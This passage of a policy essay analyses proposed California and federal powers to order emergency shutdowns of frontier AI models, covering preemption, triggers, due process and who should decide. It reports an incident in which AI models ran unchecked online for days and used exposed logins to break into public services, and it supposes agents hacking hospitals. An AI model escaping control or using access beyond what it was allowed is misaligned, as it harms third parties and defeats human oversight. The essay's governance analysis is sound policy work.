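Governor-elect Becerra promised to move quickly on a law that would require full incident reporting and give the state "real shutdown authority", Lost Coast Outpost reported. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation and similar issues, which falls short of endorsing a state power to shut down its models.

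Parag Amin, a lawyer, told Newsweek that requiring a kill switch is no different from requiring businesses to have fire extinguishers. The comparison supports a duty to have a switch but not an official order to use it, because officials don't normally make a shopkeeper spray the stock with an extinguisher when only the officials can see a fire.

Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. An ordinary bill that passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticized California's plan and the federal plans on 23 November for leaving the triggers undefined.

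### How Washington could override California

Congress could cancel much of the plan with one statute. In 2025 it considered a moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, so California would probably lose its 48-hour deadline and its mandatory outside testing. The effect on the shutdown measures is less clear. A developer could argue that a containment protocol is part of a safety framework, but an emergency order doesn't fit easily under any of the three subjects. California might therefore still be able to order a shutdown but not to make companies prepare for one.

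The president can do less alone, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force would have to persuade a judge that California's law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

Federal officials could also give a company an order that contradicts the state's. On 13 March 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable Offshore to restart oil pipelines shut since a 2015 spill, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defense. Sable restarted the pipelines the next day, without the state permits it needed and despite a court injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*. California's complaint alleges that Sable had asked for the order so it could bypass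 the state's rules.

A president who wanted to use a model for military work might try the same thing after a state shutdown. The company would then have contradictory orders and a financial reason to prefer the one that let it restart the model. California could sue, as it did over the pipelines, but the model might be running again long before a judge ruled.

### The case for a fast public power

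A company doesn't bear all the harm its model does to others, so it can gain by waiting when everyone else would be better off if it stopped the model. Suppose a developer's engineers see a 10% chance that its agents will do $1 billion of damage to other companies by morning. The expected damage is $100 million, and stopping the model overnight would cost the developer $40 million, so stopping is worthwhile overall. But if the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of any damage, it expects to lose just $25 million by waiting, which is less than the cost of stopping.

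Concern for its reputation might change the developer's decision. If a disaster would also cost it $200 million in lost business, the expected loss rises by $20 million to $45 million, and the developer should stop. Most large developers probably fear a scandal that much, but a company close to bankruptcy, or one racing a rival to a release, may not.

The other argument is that harm can spread before a court can hear the case. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days in July and used exposed logins to get into at least four public services. This is better evidence for fast reporting than for a shutdown power, because officials can't stop a model if they don't know it has escaped. But once they know, a day spent preparing court papers could allow more harm.

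American law lets officials act before a hearing in some emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a statute under which federal inspectors can halt a strip mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger. The operator can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The ruling suggests that an AI law letting officials order some shutdowns before a hearing could survive a due-process challenge if a hearing followed soon afterwards.

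### Triggers, misuse and speech

Klaassen and Frazier are right to complain that nobody has made clear when a shutdown would be justified. A mine inspector can look at a cracked dam, but an official deciding whether to stop an AI model may have to rely on some logs and a worried engineer's opinion, while the company disagrees. The company also can't plan to avoid a condition that no one has defined.

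Making the trigger precise can also make it too high. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) attacked draft legislation that Anthropic circulated because it would let the government intervene only if officials projected dozens of deaths. The headline is unfair, because a threshold for one emergency power doesn't make smaller harms lawful. But a list of observable acts would be a better trigger, because forecasting a death toll in the middle of an incident is probably harder than deciding whether a model has broken into somebody else's computer.

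Public fear could instead push officials to act too early. In a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warned that such concerns could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Officials also have a personal incentive to act too early, because they may lose their careers if they fail to stop a disaster but may get only some complaints from businesses if they order a needless shutdown.

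Officials have recently stretched emergency powers in energy policy. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how Trump directed the Energy Department to use authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. This shifted power away from the expert agency that Congress had put in charge of electricity markets and grid reliability. One of the plants, in Michigan, was due to close under a plan that state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved. If officials can treat a planned closure as an emergency, they could probably also declare one at an AI company they disliked.

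A proper statute would give some protection against misuse. After the June order against Anthropic, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* reported that American technology companies want a new law partly for this reason. They hope objective rules would be less open to political pressure than export controls. Rejecting every shutdown bill would leave the export controls in place, so critics of the bills also have to explain what should replace the power officials have already used.

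A shutdown also affects speech, because it stops people from using the model to write and find information. The U.S. Constitution probably protects text that people write with a model's help, but it is less likely to protect the model's weights.

The closest precedent favors the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court relied on the danger of China collecting users' data, not on the opinions people posted. A governor who disliked a chatbot's answers about his or her record would have a much weaker case, but might still keep the chatbot offline until a judge ruled. The statute should therefore forbid orders based on lawful speech. It couldn't exempt everything a model writes, because that would include instructions for making a pathogen.

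Users may have nobody to defend their interests, because a developer that wants government contracts might accept a bad order without challenging it, even if thousands of customers lose a service. In the Michigan case, states and public interest groups challenged the order, while the plant's owner joined the case on the government's side. An AI law should give hospitals and other affected users the same chance to go to court.

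CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device whose keys the government would have held, so one breach could have exposed many people's calls. A kill switch is less worrying if the company keeps the controls and the state can only order it to use them, so the comparison is much stronger against a design in which officials hold the keys.

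Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, objected that competition would suffer. A large company would survive a long shutdown more easily than a small company would, which is a good reason to keep shutdown orders short.

### Expiry dates, written evidence and quick review

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can keep renewing it. The Energy Department renewed an order that keeps a Colorado coal plant running despite the state's plan to close it, according to CBS News' *Federal government issues emergency order defying Colorado's plan*.

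It is safer to have someone other than the official who declared an emergency approve its renewal. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that cleared House and Senate committees in 2024 but never became law, a president's declaration of a national emergency would have ended after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Groups as politically different as the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity have called for reform of these powers, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. For AI, a court could approve renewals more easily than a legislature, which may not be in session.

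The June order gave Anthropic no details of the danger. A better law would require the official to state in writing which model the order covers, what the model did, and the conditions for lifting the order. The FRONTIER Act already requires the last of these. If time were short, the official could give the order by telephone and send the written reasons within a day. Details that would help an attacker could go to the judge and the company in a sealed document.

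Courts can review an emergency decision within days or take more than a year. On 13 November, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a permit for the Army to detonate 68 drums of unstable explosive at a plant in Iowa. Environmental groups asked the Eighth Circuit to stop it, and the court refused on 23 November in *Iowa Environmental Council, et al v. EPA, et al* (2026). In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the Michigan coal plant to stay open, and the D.C. Circuit decided *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) more than 15 months later. An AI statute should therefore set a deadline for the court as well as for the official.

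It should also specify whether a shutdown order stays in force while a court reviews it. In the Iowa case, the court suspended the permit until it ruled. That makes sense when the danger is setting off explosives, but suspending a shutdown order would turn the model back on. The order should stay in force for the few days before the first hearing, and the state should then have to justify keeping it.

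Courts also need a standard for reviewing emergency measures. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, defends a proposed test for such measures in stable democracies. The proposal assumes that courts review the measures actively and that the measures have clear expiry dates. Judges who simply trusted officials' national security claims would provide much less protection, even if they ruled quickly.

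### Company, agency, court or outside body

TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warned that a shutdown power could become a political or commercial weapon if too few people held it. If the power is spread too widely, it "becomes useless precisely when it matters most". Every possible decision-maker has a serious weakness.

| | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives |
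|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Minutes | Has the logs and the engineers | Loses revenue by stopping and may pay for only part of the harm |
| Agency | Hours, if it keeps experts on call | Depends heavily on the company's reports | Fears blame for a disaster more than the cost of a mistaken shutdown |
| Court | Hours for a temporary order, days or months for a full ruling | Learns mainly what the two sides present | Has no revenue at stake, but may defer to security officials |
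| Outside body | Hours if already on site, otherwise days | Good, if it can see live records | May want to keep the developer as a client |

Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order, normally lasting up to 14 days, without hearing the other side. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to cutting an AI system's power if private companies won't act voluntarily. Going to court works best when officials know where the system is running and have time to prepare their evidence. It works poorly for the first decision in an overnight emergency, because the judge would have to learn what an AI agent is before ruling.

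An independent verification organization could tell an agency whether the company's account was true, though its independence is less certain. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that a company couldn't drop an auditor for raising concerns. The report would also let the state license these organizations and revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise.

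The decision could pass from the company to the agency and then to a court. The company should have the first hour. If it doesn't act, the agency could order a stop for 72 hours, using evidence from an outside body if one was on site, and only a court could extend the order. For a model that earns $5 million a day, a mistaken order would then cost the company $15 million in revenue, compared with $225 million under the 45-day provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act. A short order is also easier for an official to give, because a mistake would do less damage. The 72 hours would have to include weekends, so the court would need a judge on call.

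### When the servers are somewhere else

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. A California court could order either company to stop a model that is running in Virginia or Ireland, and hold the company in contempt if it refused. The state wouldn't need the data center operator's cooperation if the company could stop the model remotely.

The company might answer that California has no right to regulate what happens in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were elsewhere. The ruling helps California if the state makes a working kill switch a condition of selling AI to Californians. An order to stop servers that only Texans use would be harder to defend, unless the state could show that the model threatened people in California.

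California has less power over a developer in Paris with no office in the state. It could ban the company from serving Californians, but the company's AI agents could still attack a hospital in Fresno. The British government made the same point about foreign models when it rejected a kill switch in September. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was published on the same day as California's report and nevertheless lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI.

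Two countries may also disagree about an order. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A few months later, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. If courts disagreed in the same way about an order to shut down an AI model, the model might stop answering people in Toronto while its agents kept working from servers in Oregon.

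Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for international cooperation on severe cross-border incidents. Governments could start by agreeing on a list of officials who can be reached by telephone at night. They could then agree to enforce each other's shutdown orders for 48 hours while their own experts reviewed the evidence. They would need to limit these orders to a short list of triggers, such as an AI agent hacking a hospital or a power company, so that no member could use them to silence a chatbot that criticized its leaders. The arrangement would work for models that companies host. If people had already downloaded the weights, each government would have to find the copies in its own country, and copies in countries outside the agreement would keep running.
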